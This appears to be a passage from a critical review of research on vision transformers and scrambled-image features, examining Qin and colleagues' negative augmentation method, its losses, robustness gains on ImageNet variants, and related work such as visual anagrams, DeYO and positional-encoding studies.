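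Qin and colleagues reasonably answer that the baseline owes much of its robustness to pre-training on ImageNet-21k, which has about ten times as many images as ImageNet. The two weaker ordinary networks were trained without that data. The shuffle-trained network used the same recipe as the baseline but still scored close to the weaker networks on ImageNet-R, so the extra images, once shuffled, seem to have provided little of their usual benefit on drawings and cartoons. This finding about shuffled training doesn't show that the features that survive shuffling are worse than other incomplete evidence. A ViT trained on heavily blurred images, or on images with half the patches missing, might lose as much on ImageNet-R for the same 5-point drop on ImageNet. Without such a comparison, the features described as non-robust may simply be incomplete.

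The training settings are another source of uncertainty. Qin and colleagues deliberately kept settings that suited intact photographs. Settings chosen for scrambled images might have raised the shuffle-trained network's scores on ImageNet and perhaps elsewhere.

### Texture, or more than texture?

To find out what the surviving features are, Qin and colleagues also ran the networks on the images of Geirhos and colleagues, such as the cat with an elephant's skin. They measured texture accuracy, which is 1 minus the shape bias. Texture accuracy rose by 4.9 to 31.1 points in the networks trained only on scrambled images. They conclude that the surviving features overlap with local texture.

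An increase in texture preference is unsurprising, because a network that never sees a whole outline cannot learn to recognise one. The size of the increase varies widely, and at the low end the preference barely changed. Burgert and colleagues objected to the background texture in these test images, which also suits a network that gathers evidence patch by patch.

Shuffling an image preserves more than its texture, since a piece 32 pixels wide keeps its colours and can contain an eye, a beak or the rim of a wheel. When Burgert and colleagues suppressed two of shape, texture and colour at a time in everyday photographs, ResNet-50s did best with only shape, worse with only texture and very badly with only colour. If the same holds for ViTs, a network that reaches 79.1% after training on shuffled images probably uses texture and also parts of objects, such as a dog's ear, which are good evidence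 for the class.

The link between reliance on texture and poor robustness is also weak. Burgert and colleagues cite earlier work in which neither shape bias nor texture bias reliably predicted how well a network generalises.

### What people can recognise

Qin and colleagues assumed that people cannot recognise the scrambled images, and the human data of Burgert and colleagues are too coarse to test this. Human accuracy could plausibly fall steeply between the 36 pieces in their data and the 144 pieces of a 32-pixel shuffle, but this has not been measured. Burgert and colleagues also did not show people rotated or infilled images. Rotated images may be easier to recognise, because by their edge measures a 6 by 6 rotation preserves 0.29 of an image's shape and a 6 by 6 shuffle only 0.18.

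Even if people can't recognize the most finely shuffled images, the surviving features may still mean something to them. Someone who can't name the object in a jumble of 144 squares at a glance might still point to the square with the feathers. The training experiment compares ordinary and unfamiliar images, so its result would be the same whether or not people could name the scrambled ones. The claim that people fail supports only the description of the features as meaningless.

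Some later methods use the same idea without human data. They belong to test-time adaptation, in which a network adjusts itself to new, unlabelled images and must decide which of its own answers to learn from. *Entropy is not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) introduced a method called DeYO, which scores each image $x$ by

$$p_{\hat y}(x) - p_{\hat y}(x'),$$

where $\hat y$ is the predicted class, $p_{\hat y}$ its probability and $x'$ a copy of the image with the object destroyed. A high score means that the answer depended on the object's shape, and DeYO learns only from images above a threshold. The researchers tried shuffling pixels, blocking out the centre and shuffling patches, and patch shuffling worked best, with a 4 by 4 grid. Weighting images by this score raised average accuracy from 43.1%, for an earlier method called Tent, to 44.9%. *ETAGE* (2024) builds on the score and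 gives the reasoning behind it: an answer that survives the shuffle may rest on spurious correlations and not on the object's shape.

The gain supports the modest claim that answers which depend on the arrangement of the pieces are better to learn from. The 4 by 4 grid is a poor fit for the stronger claim that features which survive shuffling are not robust. People kept most of their accuracy even with 36 shuffled pieces, so most of their correct answers would probably survive shuffling 16 pieces, and the score would mark many of those answers as suspect.

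### Being able to use a feature and depending on it

The largest gap in the argument is the step from the network trained on scrambled images to the ordinary ViT. Training on scrambled images shows how much the features that survive scrambling can do when there is nothing else to learn from. An ordinary ViT learns from whole photographs and may use those features only as a supplement. It loses 26 points on images shuffled in 32-pixel pieces, which suggests that position matters a good deal to it.

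Qin and colleagues can point to the ordinary ViT's confident answers on scrambled images, which show that the features that survive scrambling are often enough to determine the answer. But a network can have two sufficient reasons for an answer, and removing one doesn't show which it relied on. Their training experiment is a better reply. They penalised ViTs during training for recognising scrambled images. If ordinary ViTs made no use of the surviving features, the penalty should change little on intact images.

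A more direct test keeps the patches the same and changes the object they form. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) made pairs of pictures from the same 16 squares. The squares show, for example, a wolf in one order and an elephant in another. To make a pair, an image generator starts from noise and removes it step by step, combining its estimates for both arrangements at each step so that both end up as coherent pictures. Unlike a shuffled photograph, which has mismatched seams, both pictures are meant to look whole.

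A pair counts toward the score only if the network names both objects correctly from among nine categories. A network that ignored how the squares were arranged would tend to give both pictures the same answer and fail. Random guessing would succeed on one pair in 81, or 1.2%.

| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Anagram pairs correct |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet with 33-pixel squares | 61.3% | 5.5% |
| ViT-B/16, trained on labels | 76.4% | 23.6% |
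| DINOv2 ViT-B/14 | 84.1% | 61.1% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16, trained on images with text | 75.0% | 77.8% |

The ViT-B/16 trained on labels failed on about three quarters of the pairs, which is good evidence that some ordinary ViTs make poor use of arrangement. ResNet-50 did worse, getting 16.7% right. BagNet's score also shows that a network cannot solve the task by looking only at small areas, including those where two squares meet.

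In a second experiment, Doshi and colleagues located the difference inside the networks by restricting attention in one block at a time. DINOv2's anagram score dropped sharply when each patch could attend only to patches one or two steps away, especially when the restriction was applied in the middle blocks. The score barely changed when each patch could attend only to patches further away. The ViT trained on labels depended less on distant patches.

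These results support Qin and colleagues on the ordinary, label-trained ViT. But SigLIP, with the same patch size and nearly the same ImageNet accuracy, scores more than three times as high. So a network that cuts an image into patches need not treat them as separate pieces of evidence. How much a ViT depends on local evidence varies with its training, as does the tolerance of CNNs for shuffled patches.

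The anagram test has two limitations. The image generator was prompted to produce paintings in simple black paint on a grey background, so a network that has seen mostly photographs may fail because of the style. The test also appears to be small, since the published scores match whole numbers of pairs out of 72, one for each ordered choice of two of the nine categories. If so, the ViT trained on labels got 17 pairs right and SigLIP got 56, a difference far too large to be due to chance, but smaller gaps between networks mean little.

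In the same study, the anagram score correlated at 0.81 with accuracy on noisy images across 86 networks, against 0.62 for the usual shape-versus-texture score. This is consistent with the shuffle-trained network's large drop in accuracy on noisy images. However, the networks with the best anagram scores also tended to have been trained on far more images, which may explain some of the correlation. Training on stylised images, training against adversarial attacks and forcing the network to use fewer active units all raised the shape-versus-texture score but raised the anagram score little or not at all. The rise in texture preference that Qin and colleagues report is therefore a poor measure of how well a network uses arrangement.

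### A network that has never seen an intact image

Even the ordinary ImageNet test images are new to a ViT trained only on scrambled images, because its training images never showed a whole object. This objection is weaker for shuffling than for infilling. The original order is one of the possible random orders and as likely as any other, so a network that has learned to ignore positions should treat it like the rest. With infilling, the training images never showed what was really at the centre.

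Any such loss is already part of the 5-point drop on ImageNet, so the surviving features may be more useful than 79.1% suggests. On ImageNet-R, the images change in two ways at once, from scrambled to intact and from photographs to drawings. Testing the shuffle-trained network on shuffled drawings as well would have helped to separate the two effects.

A different experiment avoids the problem. Mannes (2026), in *Positional Encodings Anchor Spatial Structure in Vision Transformers*, trained ViTs of about 22 million parameters from scratch on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Some had one of three kinds of position signal, some had none, and some had position embeddings but received their patches in a fresh random order at every training step, which is shuffling with pieces one patch wide. Mannes then tested them on strongly compressed JPEG images and on blurred ones, and measured

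$$\text{fragility} = 1-\frac{A_{\text{shift}}}{A_{\text{normal}}},$$

the share of accuracy that a network loses when the images change.

Networks trained on shuffled patches and networks with no position signal were both considerably more fragile under JPEG compression than networks with working position signals. Under blur the gap was smaller but in the same direction. Self-attention cannot distinguish one order of patches from another without a position signal, so the networks that lacked one had no more information about layout than those trained on shuffled patches. But they were trained on intact images, so their fragility cannot come from a switch between scrambled and intact images.

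Fragility is the share of its accuracy that a network loses, so it can exaggerate the weakness of a network that starts from a lower score. The results of Qin and colleagues also look most lopsided on this measure. The networks were small, and the dataset had only 100 classes. Still, in both studies, ViTs that could not use layout were more fragile when images changed.

Mannes disagrees with Qin and colleagues about why the shuffle-trained ViT is fragile. Mannes measured whether tokens close together in the image have similar representations, then repeated the measurement with the patches shuffled at test time. In networks with a working position signal, part of this spatial order reappeared, but it followed the slots rather than the content of the patches. In the other networks it vanished. Mannes's explanation is that a stable sense of position, from any kind of position signal, makes the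 network more stable when the content of the patches is damaged. The shuffle-trained ViT would then be fragile because it lacks this sense of position, and the features it does use need not be bad. Mannes says the evidence is not strictly causal. The experiments of Qin and colleagues do not distinguish between the two explanations either, because training on shuffled images both removes the layout and forces the network to rely on single patches.

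## Negative augmentation: training against scrambled images

Qin and colleagues reasoned that if ViTs rely on features that survive scrambling but fail on unfamiliar images, training a ViT not to recognise scrambled images should make it more robust. Ordinary augmentation distorts a training image but keeps its label, so the network learns to ignore the distortion. Their remedy, negative augmentation, trains the network to treat a scrambled copy of an image differently from the original.

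The term comes from *Negative Data Augmentation* by Sinha, Ayush and colleagues (2021), who used ruined images to train image generators and to learn from unlabelled pictures. Each generator trains against a second network, which learns to tell real images from generated ones. They gave the second network ruined images as extra fakes, which steers the generator away from pictures that lack the right structure. Qin and colleagues applied the idea to classifiers trained on labels and measured the effect on robustness.

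### One training step

1. Take a batch of labelled images and compute the usual cross-entropy loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ce}}$, which is low when the network gives the correct class a high probability.
2. Make one scrambled copy $\tilde{x}$ of each image $x$ by shuffling, rotating or infilling whole patches.
3. Run the copies through the same network and compute a penalty, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{neg}}$, which is high when the network treats the copies like the originals.
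4. Add the two with a weight $\lambda$ and update the network to reduce the total:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{ce}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{neg}}$$

Qin and colleagues tried $\lambda$ values of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 and kept whichever did best on held-out images. The best value was 1.5 for 35 of their 48 models. They used the penalty in both pre-training, on images 224 pixels wide, and fine-tuning, on images 384 pixels wide. The shuffled pieces were 32 pixels wide in pre-training and 64 in fine-tuning. When they combined the method with ordinary augmentation, they scrambled the already augmented image.

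### Three penalties

The **uniform loss** trains the network to give every class the same probability on a scrambled image. With $K$ classes and $p_k(\tilde{x})$ as the probability of class $k$, the loss for one image is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{uniform}} = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ln p_k(\tilde{x})$$

Suppose that a network with 1,000 classes gives a scrambled dog a 90% probability of being a keeshond and spreads the other 10% evenly over the remaining 999 classes. Each of those classes gets about 0.0001, and the loss is

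$$-\frac{1}{1000}\Big(\ln 0.9 + 999\,\ln\frac{0.1}{999}\Big)\approx 9.20$$

The loss reaches its minimum, $\ln 1000\approx 6.91$, when every class gets 0.001. At 50% confidence it is 7.59, so most of the reduction comes as confidence falls from 90% to 50%. The loss is large even at its minimum, but training depends on its slope, which is $p_k - 1/K$ with respect to the raw score of class $k$. For the keeshond the slope is about 0.90, the same size as for the true class of an intact photograph when that class received only 10%.

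The **L2 loss** does not fix what the network should answer. It pushes the predicted probabilities for the copy away from those for the original:

$$\mathcal{L}_{2} = -\lVert p(x)-p(\tilde{x})\rVert_2$$

Qin and colleagues compare probabilities because training became numerically unstable when they compared raw scores. With the L2 loss, a network can lower its loss by confidently mislabelling scrambled images, whereas a puzzled person would be unsure. Suppose the network is 90% confident in the right class on the original image. If it spreads its probability evenly over all classes on the scrambled copy, the distance between the two outputs is about 0.90. If it is instead 90% confident in a wrong class, the distance is about 1.27, so the loss is lower.

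The **contrastive loss** works on the feature vectors just before the class scores. It pulls together images of the same class and pushes apart images of different classes. For image $i$, let $P_i$ be the other images of its class in the batch, $s_{ij}$ the cosine similarity between the feature vectors of images $i$ and $j$, and $\tau$ a temperature:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cont}} = -\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i\in B}\frac{1}{|P_i|}\sum_{j\in P_i}\ln\frac{e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}{\sum_{k\in Q_i}e^{s_{ik}/\tau}}$$

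In the ordinary contrastive loss, the set $Q_i$ contains every other image in the batch $B$. Qin and colleagues add all the scrambled copies to $Q_i$, which raises the loss whenever an image's features resemble those of a scrambled copy. A pre-training batch of 4,096 images gains 4,096 extra negatives. The ordinary loss improves robustness by itself, so a fair test of the scrambled copies needs a baseline network that already uses it. Qin and colleagues recommend the contrastive loss because it consistently did better than the other two losses.

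### What the scrambled copies added

The table shows ViT-B/16 results from several starting points. RandAugment and AugMix are ordinary augmentation methods. AugMix blends several distorted versions of an image and trains the network to make consistent predictions across them. Qin and colleagues removed from both methods any distortion that also appears in ImageNet-C.

| Training | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R |
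|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 alone | 77.6% | 6.7% | 50.8% | 20.3% |
| with rotation, uniform loss | 78.2% | 7.0% | 52.4% | 21.4% |
| RandAugment | 79.1% | 7.2% | 55.2% | 23.0% |
| with rotation, uniform loss | 79.3% | 8.1% | 56.4% | 23.8% |
| AugMix | 78.8% | 7.7% | 57.8% | 24.9% |
| with rotation, uniform loss | 79.1% | 8.2% | 58.5% | 25.7% |
| RandAugment and contrastive loss | 79.7% | 8.9% | 57.6% | 24.7% |
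| with rotated copies as negatives | 79.9% | 9.4% | 58.4% | 25.4% |
| ImageNet-21k pre-training, RandAugment | 84.4% | 28.7% | 67.2% | 38.7% |
| with shuffling, L2 loss | 84.5% | 29.7% | 68.0% | 39.6% |

The gains are small, mostly between 0.3 and 2 points. The method added 1.6 points to a plain ViT-B/16's accuracy on ImageNet-C and 1.1 on ImageNet-R, where the network still misclassified nearly four in five images. RandAugment added 4.4 and 2.7 points to the same starting scores, although part of that gain may come from longer fine-tuning (20,000 steps instead of 8,000). With RandAugment in both cases, pre-training on ImageNet-21k instead of ImageNet alone raised ImageNet-R accuracy by 15.7 points.

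Qin and colleagues tested all three kinds of scrambling with the uniform and L2 losses, on top of both RandAugment and AugMix. Negative augmentation did better in 35 of the 36 comparisons on the three harder test sets. The exception was shuffling with the L2 loss on top of RandAugment, which lowered ImageNet-R accuracy by 0.4 points. The 36 comparisons are not independent, because all the variants within a group share one baseline network, and a baseline that happened to train badly would make every variant look good.

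Repeated runs largely remove that worry for the ImageNet-21k networks. Over four runs each, the baseline scored 38.7% on ImageNet-R with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the version with shuffling and the L2 loss scored 39.6% with a standard deviation of 0.2. The 0.9-point gain is several times the spread between runs. Qin and colleagues did not repeat the other settings because of the cost.

The contrastive results are less favourable to shuffling. After ImageNet-21k pre-training, adding shuffled copies to the contrastive loss raised accuracy on ImageNet-A from 29.7% to 30.8% and on ImageNet-C from 67.6% to 68.1%, but lowered it on ImageNet-R from 39.2% to 38.6%. After pre-training on ImageNet alone, with RandAugment, the network with shuffled negatives scored 8.9% on ImageNet-A, 57.8% on ImageNet-C and 24.7% on ImageNet-R. An ablation compares these scores with RandAugment without any contrastive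 loss, which makes the gain look like 1.7 to 2.6 points. Compared with the contrastive baseline, shuffling added 0.2 points on ImageNet-C and nothing on the other sets. Rotated copies did raise accuracy there, so the kind of scrambling matters.

### Severe corruption and small images

On ImageNet-C, the gains, in points, were larger for more severe corruptions. The table shows results for rotation with the L2 loss on top of RandAugment, and the last column is calculated from the scores.

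| Severity | RandAugment | With negative augmentation | Gain in points | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.4% | 71.1% | 0.7 | 2.4% |
| 2 | 63.7% | 64.8% | 1.1 | 3.0% |
| 3 | 57.9% | 59.5% | 1.6 | 3.8% |
| 4 | 48.2% | 50.1% | 1.9 | 3.7% |
| 5 | 36.1% | 37.8% | 1.7 | 2.7% |

Negative augmentation removes nearly the same share of a network's errors at the mildest and the most severe level of corruption. With AugMix as the starting point, that share is about 2% at every level. Qin and colleagues conclude that the method is especially useful for highly corrupted images, but a network makes more errors on those images, so removing a similar share corrects more of them.

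The largest gain came on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. Qin and colleagues took a ViT-B/16 pre-trained on ImageNet-21k and applied shuffling with the uniform loss only during fine-tuning. Accuracy rose from 91.8% to 92.6% on CIFAR-100 and from 74.6% to 77.0% on CIFAR-100-C, the corrupted version.

On ImageNet, the same loss had almost no effect when used in fine-tuning alone. With RandAugment, the score on ImageNet-C went from 55.2% to 55.3% and the score on ImageNet-R did not change. Using the loss in pre-training alone gave 56.2% on ImageNet-C and 23.5% on ImageNet-R, as good as using it in both stages. The other losses, however, helped in fine-tuning. For the networks pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, using the L2 loss in fine-tuning alone gave most of the gain on ImageNet-C.

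### Is it the scrambling that helps?

Each scrambled copy also passes through the network, so negative augmentation doubles the number of images per training step. To test whether this alone explains the gains, Qin and colleagues doubled the ordinary batch from 4,096 to 8,192 images and kept the 300 passes through the data. ImageNet accuracy fell from 77.6% to 76.0% and ImageNet-R accuracy from 20.3% to 19.3%. This rules out batch size as the source of the gains but not extra computation, because doubling the batch without adding passes halves the number of updates and leaves total computation about the same. A plain ViT trained for about twice as long would better match the computation the method uses.

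The experiments also lack a more basic control, which would penalize confident answers on any kind of ruined image, such as random noise or heavily blurred photographs. That penalty might reduce overfitting in general, which ViTs trained on ImageNet alone are prone to. The gains on ImageNet-C from rotation with the uniform loss fit this possibility. They shrink from 1.6 points for the plain ViT to 1.2 with RandAugment and 0.7 with AugMix, as they would if the other augmentations already reduced overfitting. Without such a control, the gains don't prove that the features that survive patch scrambling were the problem.

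The method also worked as well with large pieces as with small ones, which casts doubt on the idea that it removes only features that mean nothing to a human viewer. When Qin and colleagues varied the pieces from 16 to 96 pixels, results on ImageNet, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R changed by less than half a point. Cutting a 384-pixel image into 96-pixel pieces gives only 16, and the standard 64-pixel setting for fine-tuning gives 36. Burgert and colleagues found that people did well on images in 36 shuffled pieces, though the test used only 16 broad categories. Many images that the method trains a ViT not to recognise are therefore probably recognisable to people.

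### Near chance on scrambled images

All three losses cut the ViTs' accuracy on scrambled images to nearly the level of random guessing. Before this training, a ViT-B/16 pre-trained on ImageNet-21k correctly classified 57.8% of images whose 32-pixel pieces had been shuffled. Qin and colleagues regard the drop as a success because they assume people do no better than random guessing on such images.

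The same training raised accuracy on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R. A model can therefore become less tolerant of shuffling while becoming more robust to new kinds of image, and a high score on shuffled images is not evidence of general robustness. Patch Mixing, by contrast, raised shuffle tolerance. Lee and colleagues found that it brought ConvNeXt's accuracy on shuffled images close to Swin's, and that it also improved accuracy when parts of the image were missing or came from other pictures. Dai and colleagues still treated shuffle scores as evidence of robustness in 2026. They reported that CODI stays slightly but consistently ahead of their DINOv2 as the shuffle grid gets finer, and they counted this as a gain alongside its gains on missing patches.

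It is less certain how much the penalty changed the way ViTs process ordinary photographs. A network can reach chance accuracy on scrambled images by no longer using the features that survive scrambling. It can also keep using those features on ordinary photographs, but learn to detect scrambled images and give uninformative predictions for them. Detection would be easy, because rotated and shuffled images have broken edges along a regular grid, and infilled ones have repeated patches.

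On images that pair one object's shape with another's texture, the plain ViT-B/16 chose the texture in 71.7% of the answers that matched either cue. After training with rotation, it chose texture 66.5% of the time with the uniform loss and 67.2% with the L2 loss. For the networks pre-trained on ImageNet-21k with RandAugment, the figure fell from 57.5% to 56.4% with shuffling and the uniform loss, and to 54.7% with the L2 loss. These changes show that the training altered how the ViTs handle intact images. But a fall of one to five points is small compared with the collapse on scrambled images, which suggests that the networks mostly learned to tell scrambled images from intact ones.

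Accuracy on intact ImageNet photographs changed little, usually rising slightly. If ordinary ViTs depended heavily on the features that survive scrambling, a penalty that removed those features should have lowered accuracy, unless other features could replace them. The results fit a weaker claim than the one Qin and colleagues make, namely that ordinary ViTs use these features to some extent and do slightly better when they use them a little less.

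Qin and colleagues also compared attention maps for ImageNet-R images that the standard ViT classified incorrectly and the retrained one classified correctly. In some, the retrained ViT attended to an object that the standard one had missed. In others, both attended to the object, but the standard ViT classified a cartoon axolotl as a goldfish, which has a similar colour, and a starfish as an ocarina. These examples were selected, so they can't show how common each pattern is, but they do show that a ViT can attend to the right part of an image and still misclassify it.

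### The same idea in convolutional networks

Qin and colleagues trained only ViTs this way. Ge, Mishra and colleagues (2021) tried a similar method on CNNs in *Robust Contrastive Learning Using Negative Samples with Diminished Semantics*. In contrastive learning without labels, the network learns to separate each image from other images, called negatives. Ge, Mishra and colleagues added a corrupted copy of each image to its negatives.

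They made the copies in two ways. The patch method cuts squares from random places in the image and tiles them into a new one, with the width of the squares chosen at random between 16 and 72 pixels. The texture method uses synthesis software to generate a seamless image from two patches of the original. In the loss, a factor $\alpha$ multiplies the similarity between a picture and its ruined copy, so a larger $\alpha$ penalizes that similarity more. Ruined copies were difficult negatives for an ordinary network, for which the average similarity between a picture and its patch-tiled copy was 0.30, compared with almost exactly 0 between a picture and an unrelated one.

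The table gives results on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, averaged over three runs. MoCo-v2 is the contrastive method used as the starting point, and ImageNet-Sketch contains sketches of ImageNet classes.

| Training | ImageNet (100 classes) | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo-v2 | 77.9% | 43.1% | 28.2% | 32.9% |
| with texture copies, α = 2 | 77.8% | 43.6% | 29.1% | 33.4% |
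| with patch copies, α = 2 | 79.4% | 45.1% | 31.8% | 34.8% |
| with patch copies, α = 3 | 75.6% | 44.5% | 34.0% | 36.9% |

The gains from patch copies at α = 2 are larger than most of those for ViTs, and the gain on sketches is four times the largest standard deviation. The gains were smaller on the full ImageNet, where in a single run they were 0.3 points on ordinary images and 1.1 points on both sketches and ImageNet-R.

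The harsher penalty led to a trade-off that doesn't appear in the ViT results. At α = 3, accuracy on sketches and artistic pictures kept rising while accuracy on ordinary photographs fell below the starting point. Accuracy fell most on fine distinctions. On the dog classes, the share of pictures assigned to the right breed fell from 72.9% to 67.6%, but the share assigned to any breed of dog barely changed, from 97.8% to 97.7%. Fur is good evidence for a breed, but a network can recognise a dog without using it. Ge and colleagues also found classes, among them dishrag and plaque, that a ResNet-50 could recognise from the texture images alone. Local features are therefore poor evidence on some images and the best evidence on others, and the term "non-robust" describes only how they behave when the style of the picture changes.

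Ge and colleagues also worried that a single convolutional layer could detect the straight seams between tiles, and they varied the tile size partly to make this harder. Their measurements suggest that the networks learned more than seam detection. Training on patch copies at α = 3 lowered the average similarity between pictures and their patch copies from 0.40 to 0.16. It also lowered the similarity between pictures and their seamless texture copies, which were not used in that training, from 0.41 to 0.19. Qin and colleagues report no equivalent check, such as testing a ViT trained against rotated pieces on shuffled ones.

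### Later work and missing tests

Later methods used scrambled images differently. *Robustifying Deep Vision Models Through Shape Sensitization* (2022) cuts one picture into 2 by 2 patches, shuffles them, and overlays the edge map of another picture, giving more weight to the shuffled picture. The combined image gets the label of the picture that supplied the edge map. This trains the network to follow the outline and ignore surface texture, whereas negative augmentation teaches it to give no clear answer.

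*Entropy is not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* uses a score that favours answers that change when the patches are shuffled. The score was most useful on images with misleading backgrounds. On Waterbirds, where the background often suggests the wrong kind of bird, earlier adaptation methods lowered accuracy on the worst-performing group of images, while the new method raised it.

Researchers who build detectors for AI-generated pictures want the network to use the features that Qin and colleagues penalise. *When Semantics Regulate* (2025) shuffles the patches that a CLIP-based detector sees, so that it relies on small traces left by the image generator instead of what the picture shows. With a ViT-L/14, 16-pixel patches worked best. Larger patches left the scene recognisable, while smaller ones also destroyed the traces.

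No independent group appears to have retrained ViTs with negative augmentation to check the original gains. *Approximate Nullspace Augmented Finetuning for Robust Vision Transformers* (Liu, Singh and colleagues, 2024) includes it as a baseline but copies the published scores, and does so unreliably. For ImageNet-C, its table is meant to give mean corruption error, which divides a network's errors by those of AlexNet, but the entry for negative augmentation, 47.6, is 100 minus the 52.4% accuracy that Qin and colleagues reported. The table also gives RandAugment the same error with and without negative augmentation, although the original accuracies were 56.4% with it and 55.2% without. Liu and colleagues' own plain ViT-B scores 41.6% on ImageNet-R, about twice the starting score of Qin and colleagues, so the table can't show which method helps more.

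No one seems to have tested whether ViTs trained this way still cope with missing patches, either. The result is hard to predict because the DeiT models trained on stylised images lost their advantage on shuffled images but kept it on images with missing patches. Infilling is the most likely to do harm, because it penalises the network for recognising an object whose centre is covered by other patches, much as an occluder would cover it. Running PatchDrop on the retrained networks would be an easy way to find out.
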